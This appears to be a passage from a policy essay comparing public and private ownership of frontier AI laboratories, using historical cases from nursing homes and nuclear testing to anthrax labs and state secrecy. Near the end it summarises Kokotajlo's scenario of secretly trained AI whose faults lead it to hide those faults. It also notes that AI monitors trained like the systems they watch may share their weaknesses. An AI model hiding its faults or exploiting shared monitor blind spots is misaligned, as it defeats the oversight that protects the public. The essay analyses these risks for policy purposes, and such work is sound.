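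This study doesn't compare public homes with private ones either. According to Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021), the researchers compared private equity with other for-profit owners to separate its effect from that of an ordinary profit motive. A 2009 BMJ review by Comondore and colleagues comes closer to a public-private comparison, because it covers 82 studies of for-profit and non-profit homes. In 40 of the studies, all the significant differences favoured non-profit homes. They all favoured for-profit homes in only three.

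Stronger profit incentives therefore seem to have done no harm at reactors but to have killed people in nursing homes. The most likely reason is that a faulty reactor stops earning money, while a nursing home with too few nurses saves on wages and keeps its beds full. Its patients are old and ill, so their families can't easily tell whether better care would have saved them. An AI agent that breaks into a customer's computers is more like the faulty reactor, while a model with a small hidden chance of causing a catastrophe is more like the understaffed nursing home.

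### Public owners under the same laws

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares how well public and private owners obeyed two American environmental laws. It uses records for 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and for 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. The comparison adjusts for differences such as size, state, past violations and local poverty.

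Public owners broke the law more often:

| Kind of violation | Public owners compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Any breach of clean-air rules | 9% more likely |
| Serious or persistent breach of clean-air rules | 20% more likely |
| Unsafe or improperly treated drinking water | 14% more violations |
| Failure to test water or report the results | 29% more violations |

The gaps are small in absolute terms. In a typical year, just over 5% of the power plants and hospitals were serious violators, so the 20% gap means about one extra violator in every hundred. The clean-air difference was too small to distinguish from chance when Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility. A 2008 study by Wallsten and Kosec concluded that public and private water systems differed little in compliance, although Konisky and Teodoro think its results broadly agree with theirs.

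They explain the gap by what it costs each owner to obey. A company can often raise its prices to pay for a new filter. The manager of a city's water system has to persuade politicians to raise the money, and voters dislike higher water bills. Breaking the law is also cheaper for a public body. A fine takes money from the same public that the regulator is trying to protect, and the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put the US Navy out of business. Among power plants and hospitals that had broken the rules, regulators were about 20% less likely to fine the public ones. (Other differences in punishment could have been chance.)

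Some public bodies get the law changed instead. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company, fought environmental laws that stood in the way of its Tellico Dam. It lost in court, but Congress then exempted it. The political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal had already suggested in 1977 that people who want more regulation might do better to leave daily management in private hands.

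These findings give some quantitative support to Thierer's complaint that an owner regulates itself poorly. But most of the public facilities belonged to cities and counties, while federal and state officials enforced the rules, so the regulator usually wasn't the owner. A federal AI laboratory under a federal inspector might be even harder to control. Private companies may also have avoided buying the oldest and dirtiest facilities, which would make public owners look worse than they are. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) notes that privatization is "not the only solution" and suggests giving public agencies more help and stronger incentives to comply.

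The biggest gap was in testing and reporting. This is discouraging for public AI, because testing models properly and telling outsiders the results is much of what people want from a safer laboratory. Testing and reporting are also probably the fairest basis for comparing managers, since a utility can have bad source water through no fault of its own but has little excuse for failing to take a sample.

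### Challenger and the 737 MAX

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold weather would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints. Earlier flights had returned with damaged rings. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company withdrew its advice. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

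NASA had no shareholders, but it had promised frequent, cheap flights and was planning 24 a year when it had managed only nine in 1985. Delays made those promises harder to defend to Congress. Thiokol, a private contractor, did have a profit motive, and it was negotiating its next contract with NASA. The Challenger disaster shows that a public owner can create dangerous schedule pressure, though fear of losing business may have made Thiokol more likely to give in to it.

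Boeing rushed to launch the 737 MAX in 2011 after learning that American Airlines was about to order a competing aircraft from Airbus. To attract buyers, it promised that pilots of older 737s wouldn't need expensive simulator training, and it agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots did need it. The plane had new software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's readings, and Boeing left this software out of the pilots' manuals. Faulty readings contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

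The MAX's outside regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, was not very effective. It let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, and Boeing pilots misled it about the software. After the first crash, the agency estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, far more than a safer design would have. So a company with strong financial reasons to be careful can still take a terrible risk if its managers don't believe the danger is real. NASA's managers also underestimated the danger. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger disaster, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers' estimates were closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two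 shuttles in 135 flights.

Ownership did affect who could intervene. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the second crash, and many other countries did so before the United States. No foreign regulator had authority over the space shuttle, and NASA judged for itself whether it was safe to fly. NASA lost Columbia in 2003 after accepting damage from falling foam on earlier flights, much as it had accepted damaged O-rings before losing Challenger. A government's own AI project would also judge its own safety without foreign oversight, and its position would be worse if it were as secret as a weapons or biodefence laboratory. A company that sells its models abroad has to satisfy foreign governments as well as its own.

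### What carries over to AI

NASA was under schedule pressure even without a profit motive, and an AI project that Congress had told to beat China would be too. The finding that profit does the most harm where nobody can see the damage probably also applies to AI, since it depends on what outsiders can observe and very little on the technology.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor, which is partly why reactor owners lose money when they are careless. American AI companies have no federal regulator with a comparable routine power, and the White House Accord is voluntary. Selling more shares in AI companies or putting them under more pressure to earn profits could therefore be much worse for safety than selling reactors was. By the same reasoning, giving a regulator the power to shut down private laboratories might provide some of the safety that advocates expect from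 public ownership.

The hazards of AI are also less well understood. Water utilities know which chemicals to test for and how much of each the law allows, but AI developers have no agreed limit on, for example, how often a model may deceive its users in a test. An inspector would therefore struggle to prove a violation by any owner, and safety depends more on how careful whoever controls the laboratory is.

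A more basic difficulty is that catastrophes are too rare to learn from. Suppose three private laboratories each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and three public ones each have half that chance. On average, the private laboratories would cause one about every 330 years and the public ones about every 670. The first catastrophe might leave nobody to learn from it, and even if people survived, the laboratories' records wouldn't show which owners were safer until long after it mattered.

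Nuclear regulators partly avoid this problem by counting unplanned shutdowns, which happen often enough to compare. AI regulators could compare public and private laboratories by counting cases where an agent exceeds its authority or a safeguard fails. They would still have to assume, as Hausman did, that small failures predict large ones. They would also need every laboratory to report its failures the same way, but in Konisky and Teodoro's records public owners had their worst results on testing and reporting.

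## Accidents in government weapons and biodefence laboratories

Since the Second World War, governments have run laboratories where a mistake could kill thousands of people. Critics of state ownership often cite these laboratories' accidents, most of which are hard to blame on profit. But the accidents had very different causes, and a state AI project could avoid some of those causes more easily than others.

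### Setting fire to the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to make atoms in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread until it consumed the whole atmosphere, as Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) explains. Arthur Compton, who led part of the Manhattan Project, thought it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk this, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

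Teller and Emil Konopinski, another physicist on the project, worked out that burning air would radiate heat away faster than fusion could replace it. The best-known written version of the calculation dates from 1946, a year after the first test. It concludes that a self-sustaining reaction is unlikely at any temperature. But at temperatures far above a bomb's, the losses are only about 1.6 times the gains, and the report recommends more research.

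The scientists were right, and the disaster they had considered didn't happen. But the only people who had checked the calculation were working on the bomb, and the rest of the world learned about the risk after the project had taken it. The people who checked it didn't stand to make money from the bomb. An AI company that decides for itself that a model won't cause a disaster is asking for the same trust, and a secret state laboratory that did so would be too.

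### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It exploded with a force of 15 megatons, roughly twice what its designers expected. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands more than 100 miles away within hours and exposed about 665 islanders to too much radiation, according to *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013). The fallout also landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. The accident became world news when the boat returned to port with 23 sick men, one of whom died that September.

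Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014) gives the usual explanation for the accident, which is that scientists got the yield wrong. In the popular version, they overlooked how one form of lithium in the bomb would behave. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call that version false because modern calculations at two weapons laboratories show that this lithium added little to the explosion. They think nobody may ever know the real reason.

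The yield probably wasn't the main problem. The designers had warned that 15 megatons was possible, and the task force planned its safety measures for the highest possible yield. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that a bomb of the expected size would still have contaminated the islands, since a 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud almost as large.

In their account, the fatal mistake was underestimating the fallout. After a similar test in 1952, researchers could account for only about 5% of the debris. Some concluded that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere, where it would lose most of its radioactivity before coming down. For Bravo, planners therefore assumed that dangerous fallout would come from a column 15 miles wide, but it came from a cloud about 100 miles wide.

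They had added safety margins by allowing for 12 hours of fallout instead of 6, and for finer particles that would drift farther. These margins made the predictions slightly more cautious but did not correct the faulty model behind them. An AI developer could make the same mistake by doubling its tests for the dangers it already knows about.

Nobody needed the profit motive to create pressure over dates. The winds were better on February 27 and 28, but the task force had orders not to fire before March 1. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, later told the press that the wind had shifted unexpectedly. Nine days after that, the task force told his headquarters that the forecast had been nearly right. (Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a Defense Department agency, so they had some reason to defend the task force, but they still blame its model.)

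### Mayak and Rocky Flats

Mayak was a state-owned Soviet plant in the Urals that had to meet quotas for plutonium. In September 1957 the cooling system failed on a tank of radioactive waste, and nobody fixed it. The waste dried out, heated up and exploded. Wind carried the contamination some 300 kilometres, and the authorities eventually moved about 10,000 people, many of whom had been eating contaminated food for months. Nobody knows how many later died of cancer. The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev made the accident public in 1976, and the Soviet government admitted it in 1989.

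Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons, is harder to assign to one side of the argument, because the US government owned it but paid Dow Chemical and later Rockwell International to run it. Plutonium caught fire there in 1957 and 1969, and drums of contaminated oil leaked into the soil for years. After the 1969 fire, independent scientists tested soil outside the fence and found plutonium in it. Workers inhaled plutonium, and scientists still dispute how much harm the plant did to its neighbours.

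In June 1989, federal agents raided the plant after allegations of environmental crimes. Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten of them in 1992 and paid $18.5 million, which was less than it had received in bonuses for running the plant. Rockwell had a profit motive, but the government decided what the bonuses rewarded, and it mainly wanted weapons. After the raid, the energy secretary, James Watkins, ordered that at least 51% of a contractor's bonus depend on safety, health and the environment, a condition the government could have written into the contract decades earlier.

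Hart and colleagues are concerned with things a government wants but can't write into a contract. At Rocky Flats, the government itself didn't care enough about safety, so replacing Rockwell's managers with civil servants might not have changed much.

### Anthrax

Much of the secret Soviet programme that broke the 1972 treaty on biological weapons took place at Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. According to defectors, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

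In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged air filter and that the next shift started up without a new one. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and his colleagues investigated in Russia in the early 1990s and published their findings in *Science* in 1994. Two local pathologists had hidden notes and tissue samples from the autopsies. The team mapped where the victims had been on a particular Monday and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Animals had died farther along the same line.

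The American cases did much less damage. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to journalists and two senators, killing 5 people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a vaccine scientist at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council panel said in 2011 that the scientific evidence by itself couldn't prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, this was deliberate misuse by a man who had passed the government's checks. The FBI suggested he wanted to save a struggling vaccine programme, so ambition may have motivated him as money might motivate someone at a company.

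In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax in a supposedly dead sample from Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah. The Pentagon discovered that Dugway had sent live samples to nearly 200 laboratories over about a decade. Its method of killing the bacteria didn't always work, and its tests were not sensitive enough to detect this. About 30 people took antibiotics as a precaution, but nobody fell ill. An army inquiry blamed complacent leadership.

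In July 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian health agency, ordered Fort Detrick's laboratory to stop working with the most dangerous germs. A flood had wrecked the laboratory's system for sterilizing waste water the year before. Inspectors found that the replacement didn't meet the required standard and that staff weren't following procedures. There were no known infections or leaks outside the laboratory. The halt became public within weeks, although the CDC refused to give details, citing national security. The agency let some of the work resume that November.

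At Fort Detrick, the CDC shut down part of another federal agency's laboratory before anyone got hurt. It could do this because the law let it withdraw the laboratory's permission to handle the germs. Thierer's worry that a government can't regulate itself therefore isn't always right. This makes the case one of the better arguments for public ownership, although critics also count it as another failure.

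### Can an organization prevent accidents?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. Their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresees, and trouble spreads too quickly for anyone to step in. Safety devices can make matters worse by adding more parts that can fail.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more optimistic. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where accidents are surprisingly rare, and called them high-reliability organizations. The leaders of these organizations put safety ahead of other goals, and their systems have backups. Junior staff can stop an operation if they see a problem, and everyone trains constantly and learns from small mistakes.

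The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No American weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, which seems to support the optimists, but Sagan found many close calls in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder and shot at it. His alarm set off the wrong bell at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots who thought war had started headed for the runway in nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove out and stopped them.

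A backup can also create danger. The air force kept a bomber near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that the crew could report whether the base was still there if the radar went silent. In 1968 a bomber on this duty crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs on board. If one had gone off, it could have destroyed both the radar and the bomber, which would have looked like a Soviet attack.

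A backup safeguard adds less protection if it can fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose two safeguards each fail 1 time in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But if a tenth of their failures have a shared cause, such as a power cut, both fail about 1 time in 1,000, or roughly ten times as often. AI developers often plan to have one AI system monitor another, and two systems with similar training could easily share a weakness.

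Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the history better. He also thought organizations learn less than the optimists hope, because people who fear blame hide their mistakes and managers see near-disasters as proof that safeguards work. La Porte replied that the two theories were less opposed than Sagan claimed, and that his own group had never said good organization could prevent every accident.

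Neither theory depends much on ownership. Perrow would worry about frontier AI whoever owned it, since groups of AI agents can act together very quickly in ways nobody planned, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The Berkeley group would ask whether leaders put safety first, which would be hard for both a government racing China and a company close to running out of money.

### The navy's reactors

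The best counter-example is the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. Its first submarine, the Nautilus, went to sea in 1955. The programme says that its reactors have since run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. These reactors are in warships, whose crews are often in their early twenties.

Most explanations start with Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the programme for over three decades. He personally interviewed officers who wanted to join and insisted that operators understand the physics of a reactor as well as the instructions for running it. His representatives at shipyards and contractors reported directly to him. Crews had to report small errors so that the whole fleet could learn from them. One office is responsible for each reactor from its design to its disposal, so it can't save money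 by leaving a problem to someone else. By law, the director serves for eight years, which makes the job less dependent on who is president.

The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia recommended the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme as a model for NASA. It especially liked that the engineers who judge safety don't answer to the managers responsible for cost and schedule. Private companies, including Westinghouse and General Electric, did much of the design work for Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme, so for-profit contractors can do careful work for a customer who checks it.

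The record isn't perfect. The submarine Thresher sank in 1963, killing all 129 people on board. Investigators thought a leaking pipe had probably made the reactor shut itself down, as it was designed to, leaving the crew without the power to surface.

The naval reactors' clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. America's commercial reactors have had one major accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in roughly 4,500 reactor-years. At the same accident rate, naval reactors would have had about a 1-in-5 chance of completing 7,000 reactor-years without one. They may well be safer than commercial reactors, but the lack of accidents isn't enough to prove it.

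Other state programmes using similar technology did far worse. An explosion at a small US Army reactor in Idaho killed three men in 1961, and several Soviet submarines had fatal reactor accidents. The US government owned both the army's and the navy's reactors, and the Soviet reactors were also state-owned, so Rickover's methods explain the US Navy's record better than public ownership does.

Those methods would be hard to copy in AI. Rickover's engineers knew what happens inside a reactor and could calculate how close it was to danger, while AI researchers often can't explain why a model did something. Rickover also had one customer and could delay a ship without losing the order to a competitor. A public AI laboratory might be in that position if its government wasn't racing anyone.

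### What the list of accidents leaves out

To judge how careful governments are, we need to know how often they did dangerous work as well as how often it failed. Laboratories don't list the days when nothing went wrong, but nuclear tests are a rare case where the total is known. Kunkle and Ristvet record 67 American tests in the Marshall Islands, and describe Bravo as the only American test that quickly harmed civilians. One failure in 67 is awful for something so dangerous, but the record looks worse if we consider Bravo alone. The number of failures also depends on what we call a failure, since every test at Bikini in the same spring as Bravo left measurable contamination on Rongelap, an inhabited atoll.

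No one can compare the accident rates of public and private germ laboratories, because no public record covers both their accidents and how much work they do with dangerous germs. If public laboratories had 40 accidental infections over ten years and private ones had 10, the public ones would have four times as many in total. But if they also did eight times as much of this work, they would have half as many infections per experiment.

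Governments also take on work that companies can't or won't do. Private companies don't test hydrogen bombs on their own account, so they have had no accident like the Bravo test. But companies have made similar mistakes when they have done comparable work. In 1955 Cutter Laboratories, a California drug company, sold polio vaccine containing live virus that it thought it had killed. The vaccine paralysed about 200 people and killed 10. Dugway made much the same mistake with anthrax, but nobody was harmed, partly by luck.

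Private laboratories may also look safer because outsiders hear less about them. Journalists can use freedom-of-information law to request records from a federal laboratory but not from a company. An American company that takes no federal money and avoids the listed germs has few duties to report a laboratory accident. But in Konisky and Teodoro's records, public owners were worse than private ones at reporting, so it isn't clear which way the missing reports would bias the comparison.

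The accidents at Mayak and Sverdlovsk count against the idea that public ownership by itself makes a laboratory careful. But they can't show that a private owner would have done the same work more safely.

### A watchdog without teeth

The US Department of Energy owns most of the country's nuclear weapons plants and also sets their safety rules. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a set of the department's own slides, describes the energy secretary as both "operator and regulator". In 1988 Congress created the independent Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee the department. According to a report by Congress's auditors, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (GAO, 2025), the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had shaken public trust, and the winding down of the Cold War made it easier to put safety before production.

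The Board should have five expert members, with no more than three from one party. A staff of about 110 watches roughly 100 facilities, and some of its inspectors work permanently at the sites. The Board can't make rules, impose fines or close a plant. It publishes its recommendations, and the secretary has to answer them in writing. Its inspectors resemble Amodei's embedded evaluators, but they lack the legal backing he wants evaluators to have.

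What the Board has achieved is hard to measure because nobody knows which accidents would have happened without it, but it has found problems. In January 2024 it reported that Los Alamos hadn't analysed some possible accidents involving radioactive material on its roads, such as a truck going over a cliff. An earlier recommendation led Los Alamos to strengthen its plutonium building against earthquakes. But the department rejected the Board's recommendation on a tritium plant in South Carolina. The Board was overseeing both Los Alamos and an underground waste store in New Mexico when, in 2014, a badly packed drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in the store, contaminating 22 workers and closing the site for nearly three years.

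The Board has also damaged itself. Reviews in 2018 found that its members were feuding and that staff morale had collapsed. According to the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group, the department tried to restrict the Board's access to sites and information that same year, until Congress intervened.

Since 2025 the Board has lost much of its remaining influence. Shetty (2025) reported in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* that it fell to two members in January 2025, one short of the number it needs to vote, and to one in October. According to The Spokesman-Review, the Board would lose the power to make formal recommendations after a year without enough members. It still had only one member in July 2026 (ExchangeMonitor, *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says*, 2026).

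The department then began to restrict the safety board's access. In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) told Congress that the department had not refused any of its requests in the previous six months. A year later, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reported eight outright refusals and the worst access problems in its history. The board could not finish a review of the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear weapons at the Pantex plant in Texas, where a stray current could be very dangerous. In an April letter to the energy secretary, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) also complained that the department hadn't shared a memo on dropping the principle that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable.

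The department's officials argued that some of the meetings and papers were internal or concerned buildings outside the Board's remit. That may be true in some cases, but the Board is legally entitled to whatever access it "considers necessary", and the refusals came while the department was increasing production and rewriting its safety rules. In November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada nuclear site. By then the public could see less too, because the Board had suspended many of its routine safety reports in July, according to *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (ExchangeMonitor, 2026).

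The department cooperated with the Board for most of three decades, so advice without enforcement can work while the owner is willing to listen. It stopped working well when the owner was in a hurry, which is when a public AI laboratory would need it most. The CDC's halt at Fort Detrick suggests that a watchdog inside the same government can do better if the laboratory needs its permission to operate. A president could still weaken such a watchdog by leaving its posts empty or replacing its head. The navy's reactors have the best record of all and are exempt from the Board's oversight, so outside inspection can't be the only way to run a dangerous programme well.

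## Secrecy and outside scrutiny

When the Energy Department refused to let the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board into meetings, the Board could still complain to Congress in public letters. Private companies have no such watchdog. A state-owned AI laboratory could therefore be easier to inspect than OpenAI or Anthropic, depending on how much of its work the government made secret. A government that thinks AI could decide a war would probably make most of it secret.

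### Who can look inside

The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 lets anyone request a US federal agency's records without giving a reason, and sue if the agency refuses. Congress can question officials and cut a programme's budget, and its auditors can examine almost any federal programme. Most large departments also have an inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct from inside and reports to both Congress and the head of the department. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, so they are a weak check on a president who opposes their oversight.

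Congress can also question company executives, but the other tools mostly don't apply to companies, which face different kinds of scrutiny. A listed company has to tell investors about serious risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. This law is meant to protect investors, though, so it works less well for dangers that fall mainly on everyone else. Anyone who sues a company can also demand internal documents, which is how the public learned of Altman's 2015 message to Musk about beating Google to powerful AI.

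Rivals and millions of customers look for faults in AI companies' models. A laboratory that built systems only for the army would have neither group checking its work. Company employees can also talk to journalists, as OpenAI's did about the rushed tests of GPT-4o. They risk losing their jobs and perhaps being sued, but they don't usually risk prison.

### What classification does to these tools

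Classification legally restricts information to people the government has cleared to see it. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it. A company's own research normally meets none of these conditions. If the government bought the company, it would own all the research, and officials could start classifying it the same day.

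Nuclear information is subject to a stricter rule. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its successor, information about designing nuclear weapons or making the material for them is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer had no access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so the higher courts never decided whether the rule was constitutional.

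No such law covers AI. If Congress passed one, a university researcher who found that a common training method makes models deceptive might need the government's permission to warn anyone.

Even ordinary classification takes away most of the ways the public can scrutinize a government project. Freedom-of-information law exempts classified records, and an agency can sometimes refuse to say whether a record exists. Members of Congress can hear secret evidence in closed session, but they usually can't check it with an independent expert afterwards. The defense secretary can stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, though Congress must be told. An employee who gives classified documents to a newspaper can go to prison.

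The 2009 order forbids officials to classify something just because it is embarrassing or shows that they broke the law. But only people with clearances can check whether they obey.

### The plutonium patients

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors in the American nuclear weapons programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body gets rid of it. They didn't expect the injections to help the patients. When the Atomic Energy Commission inherited the programme, it had no documents to prove that the patients had consented.

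Hymer Friedell, a senior doctor in the wartime programme, had recommended releasing a report on two of the patients because he thought the secrecy rules didn't cover it, but the Commission refused. *The AEC's Reaction*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, reports that one Commission officer feared a "devastating lawsuit" and thought the report's cold tone would upset the public. An April 1947 memo told staff to classify any paper on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", according to Deseret News' *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994). That July, the heads of two research divisions at Argonne, a national laboratory near Chicago, said that publication wouldn't harm the national interest, but the Commission still refused.

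The Commission did write rules for future experiments. By November 1947, it required doctors to have a reasonable hope of helping the patient and to get the patient's informed consent in writing. But it used the same rules to decide which old experiments it could make public, and those that hadn't met the rules stayed secret.

A fuller report on the injections, finished in 1950, shaped safety procedures for plutonium, but the public couldn't get it until 1971. A newsletter wrote about human radiation experiments in 1976, and a magazine did so in 1981 with the help of freedom-of-information requests. Most Americans heard about the patients only after The Albuquerque Tribune told their story in November 1993. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, then began to open her department's files, and President Clinton appointed a committee to investigate.

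The *ACHRE Report* (1995), by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, documents secrecy about more than plutonium. In the early 1950s, officials kept quiet about collecting human tissue to study nuclear fallout. The committee could easily document their worries about public relations but struggled to find a security reason for the secrecy. Researchers used a cover story to get the bones of stillborn babies. Officials told the public that they kept secrets only for national security, but among themselves they discussed lawsuits and bad publicity. When they had no grounds to classify something, they sometimes asked researchers not to tell the press.

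The committee accepted that some of the secrecy was justified, and it found very few cases after about 1950 in which the government had classified even the existence of an experiment on people.

Supporters of public ownership can point out that the US government eventually opened its files and paid for an investigation into its own conduct. Companies rarely do that voluntarily. The American tobacco industry hid what it knew about smoking for decades, until lawsuits forced it to publish millions of pages of internal documents in 1998. Both kinds of owner hid things that outsiders eventually uncovered. But the plutonium patients' story took almost 50 years to reach a wide audience, and disclosure that slow would be useless for a frontier model, which goes out of date in months.

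### A report the judges never read

On October 6, 1948, an engine caught fire on a B-29 bomber over Waycross, Georgia, during a test of secret electronic equipment. Nine of the 13 people on board died, including three civilian engineers whose widows sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force wouldn't show it even to the judge, so he treated the Air Force as negligent and awarded the widows $225,000.

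This was a sensible compromise, since the government could keep its secret if it was willing to lose the case. An appeals court agreed with the judge. The court warned that if the government won, it might next withhold records merely because they embarrassed officials (Fisher, *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*).

The Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three. In *United States v. Reynolds*, Chief Justice Fred Vinson (1953) wrote that if there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, a court shouldn't insist on an examination of the evidence, "even by the judge alone, in chambers". He thought the accident report, which the justices hadn't read, might well mention the electronic equipment, and that the widows should have accepted the Air Force's offer to let them question the three surviving crew members. The widows settled for $170,000, reluctantly, according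 to the ABA Journal's *A State Secrets Doctrine Is Born on March 9, 1953*.

In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, discovered online that the government had declassified its old accident reports, and she ordered this one. The Air Force had failed to modify the bomber's exhaust assembly as ordered, and the assembly was the apparent source of the fire. It also hadn't briefed the civilians properly on what to do in an emergency. Stephens (2003), in *Supreme Court Filing Claims Air Force, Government Fraud in 1953 Case*, reviewed the papers and found nothing obviously sensitive.

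The families argued that the Air Force had deceived the courts, but they lost. Judge Ruggero Aldisert (2005), in *Herring v. United States*, held that the Air Force's claim of secrecy could reasonably have covered the workings of the B-29 as well as the equipment, so the families hadn't proved that it lied. The Department of Justice's brief, *Herring v. United States*, pointed out that the report described an "electronics project" and said the aircraft had to be able to drop bombs and fly above 20,000 feet. This information might have been useful to a Soviet spy.

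Fisher, a constitutional specialist at the Library of Congress, thinks the officials misled the Supreme Court. Even if they were honest, an entire report that blamed the Air Force stayed secret because of a few possibly sensitive details, which a judge could have removed after reading it in private.

The Air Force also had a more sympathetic reason for secrecy. It argued that crews and mechanics would admit fewer mistakes if lawyers could use their statements in court. The same is probably true of AI engineers. But a laboratory could keep individual engineers' statements confidential and still publish what went wrong.

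The government can also use this privilege to protect private contractors. Nira Schwartz, a former employee of the defence company TRW, sued the company, alleging that it had faked tests of whether a missile defence system could tell missiles from decoys. Stephens reports that a court dismissed her case in 2003 after the government said disclosing the key evidence would endanger national security. A private AI developer with classified contracts could get the same protection against an employee who accused it of faking safety tests. Soft nationalization could therefore bring much of the secrecy of a state project without giving the public any shares.

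### Kokotajlo's argument against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against secrecy in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025. He has in mind a private company working with the White House. He guesses that a new capability already exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it, and he expects leaders to keep AGI secret for longer while they use it to build stronger AI.

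He thinks they would tell the president. A president who first learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew about it and had agreed to help would see the whistleblower as a traitor.

A few dozen people would then check whether the systems could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo expects hurried development to produce several faults, including some that lead a system to hide its faults. Once AI is more capable than its developers, one fault of that sort could be catastrophic. He thinks the most likely outcome is a dangerous system that the people in charge believe is safe. If the system did work as they wanted, those few people would have enormous power, and almost nobody else would know enough to object.

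His argument applies at least as well to a state-owned project. The president would know about it from the start, and security clearances would keep the group small.

A rough calculation shows how much the number of reviewers matters. If a safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough to use, contains a serious mistake that each expert has a 1-in-1,000 chance of spotting, 30 experts reading independently have a 3% chance of finding it. With 10,000 experts, at least one will almost certainly find it. For an easier mistake, which each expert has a 1-in-50 chance of spotting, 30 experts have a 45% chance. In practice, extra readers help less than this because experts share training and blind spots, and they don't help if managers ignore the mistakes they find.

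Kokotajlo proposes a number close to that larger one. He wants companies to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. The companies would also publish their safety cases and their best test results, and let employees criticize the safety cases in public without asking first. They would keep the weights secret so that terrorists couldn't run the models.

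### What publishing gives away

Kokotajlo admits that some bad actors would learn things sooner with more openness. He doesn't think China would learn much from it, because he expects Chinese spies to find out anyway. Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

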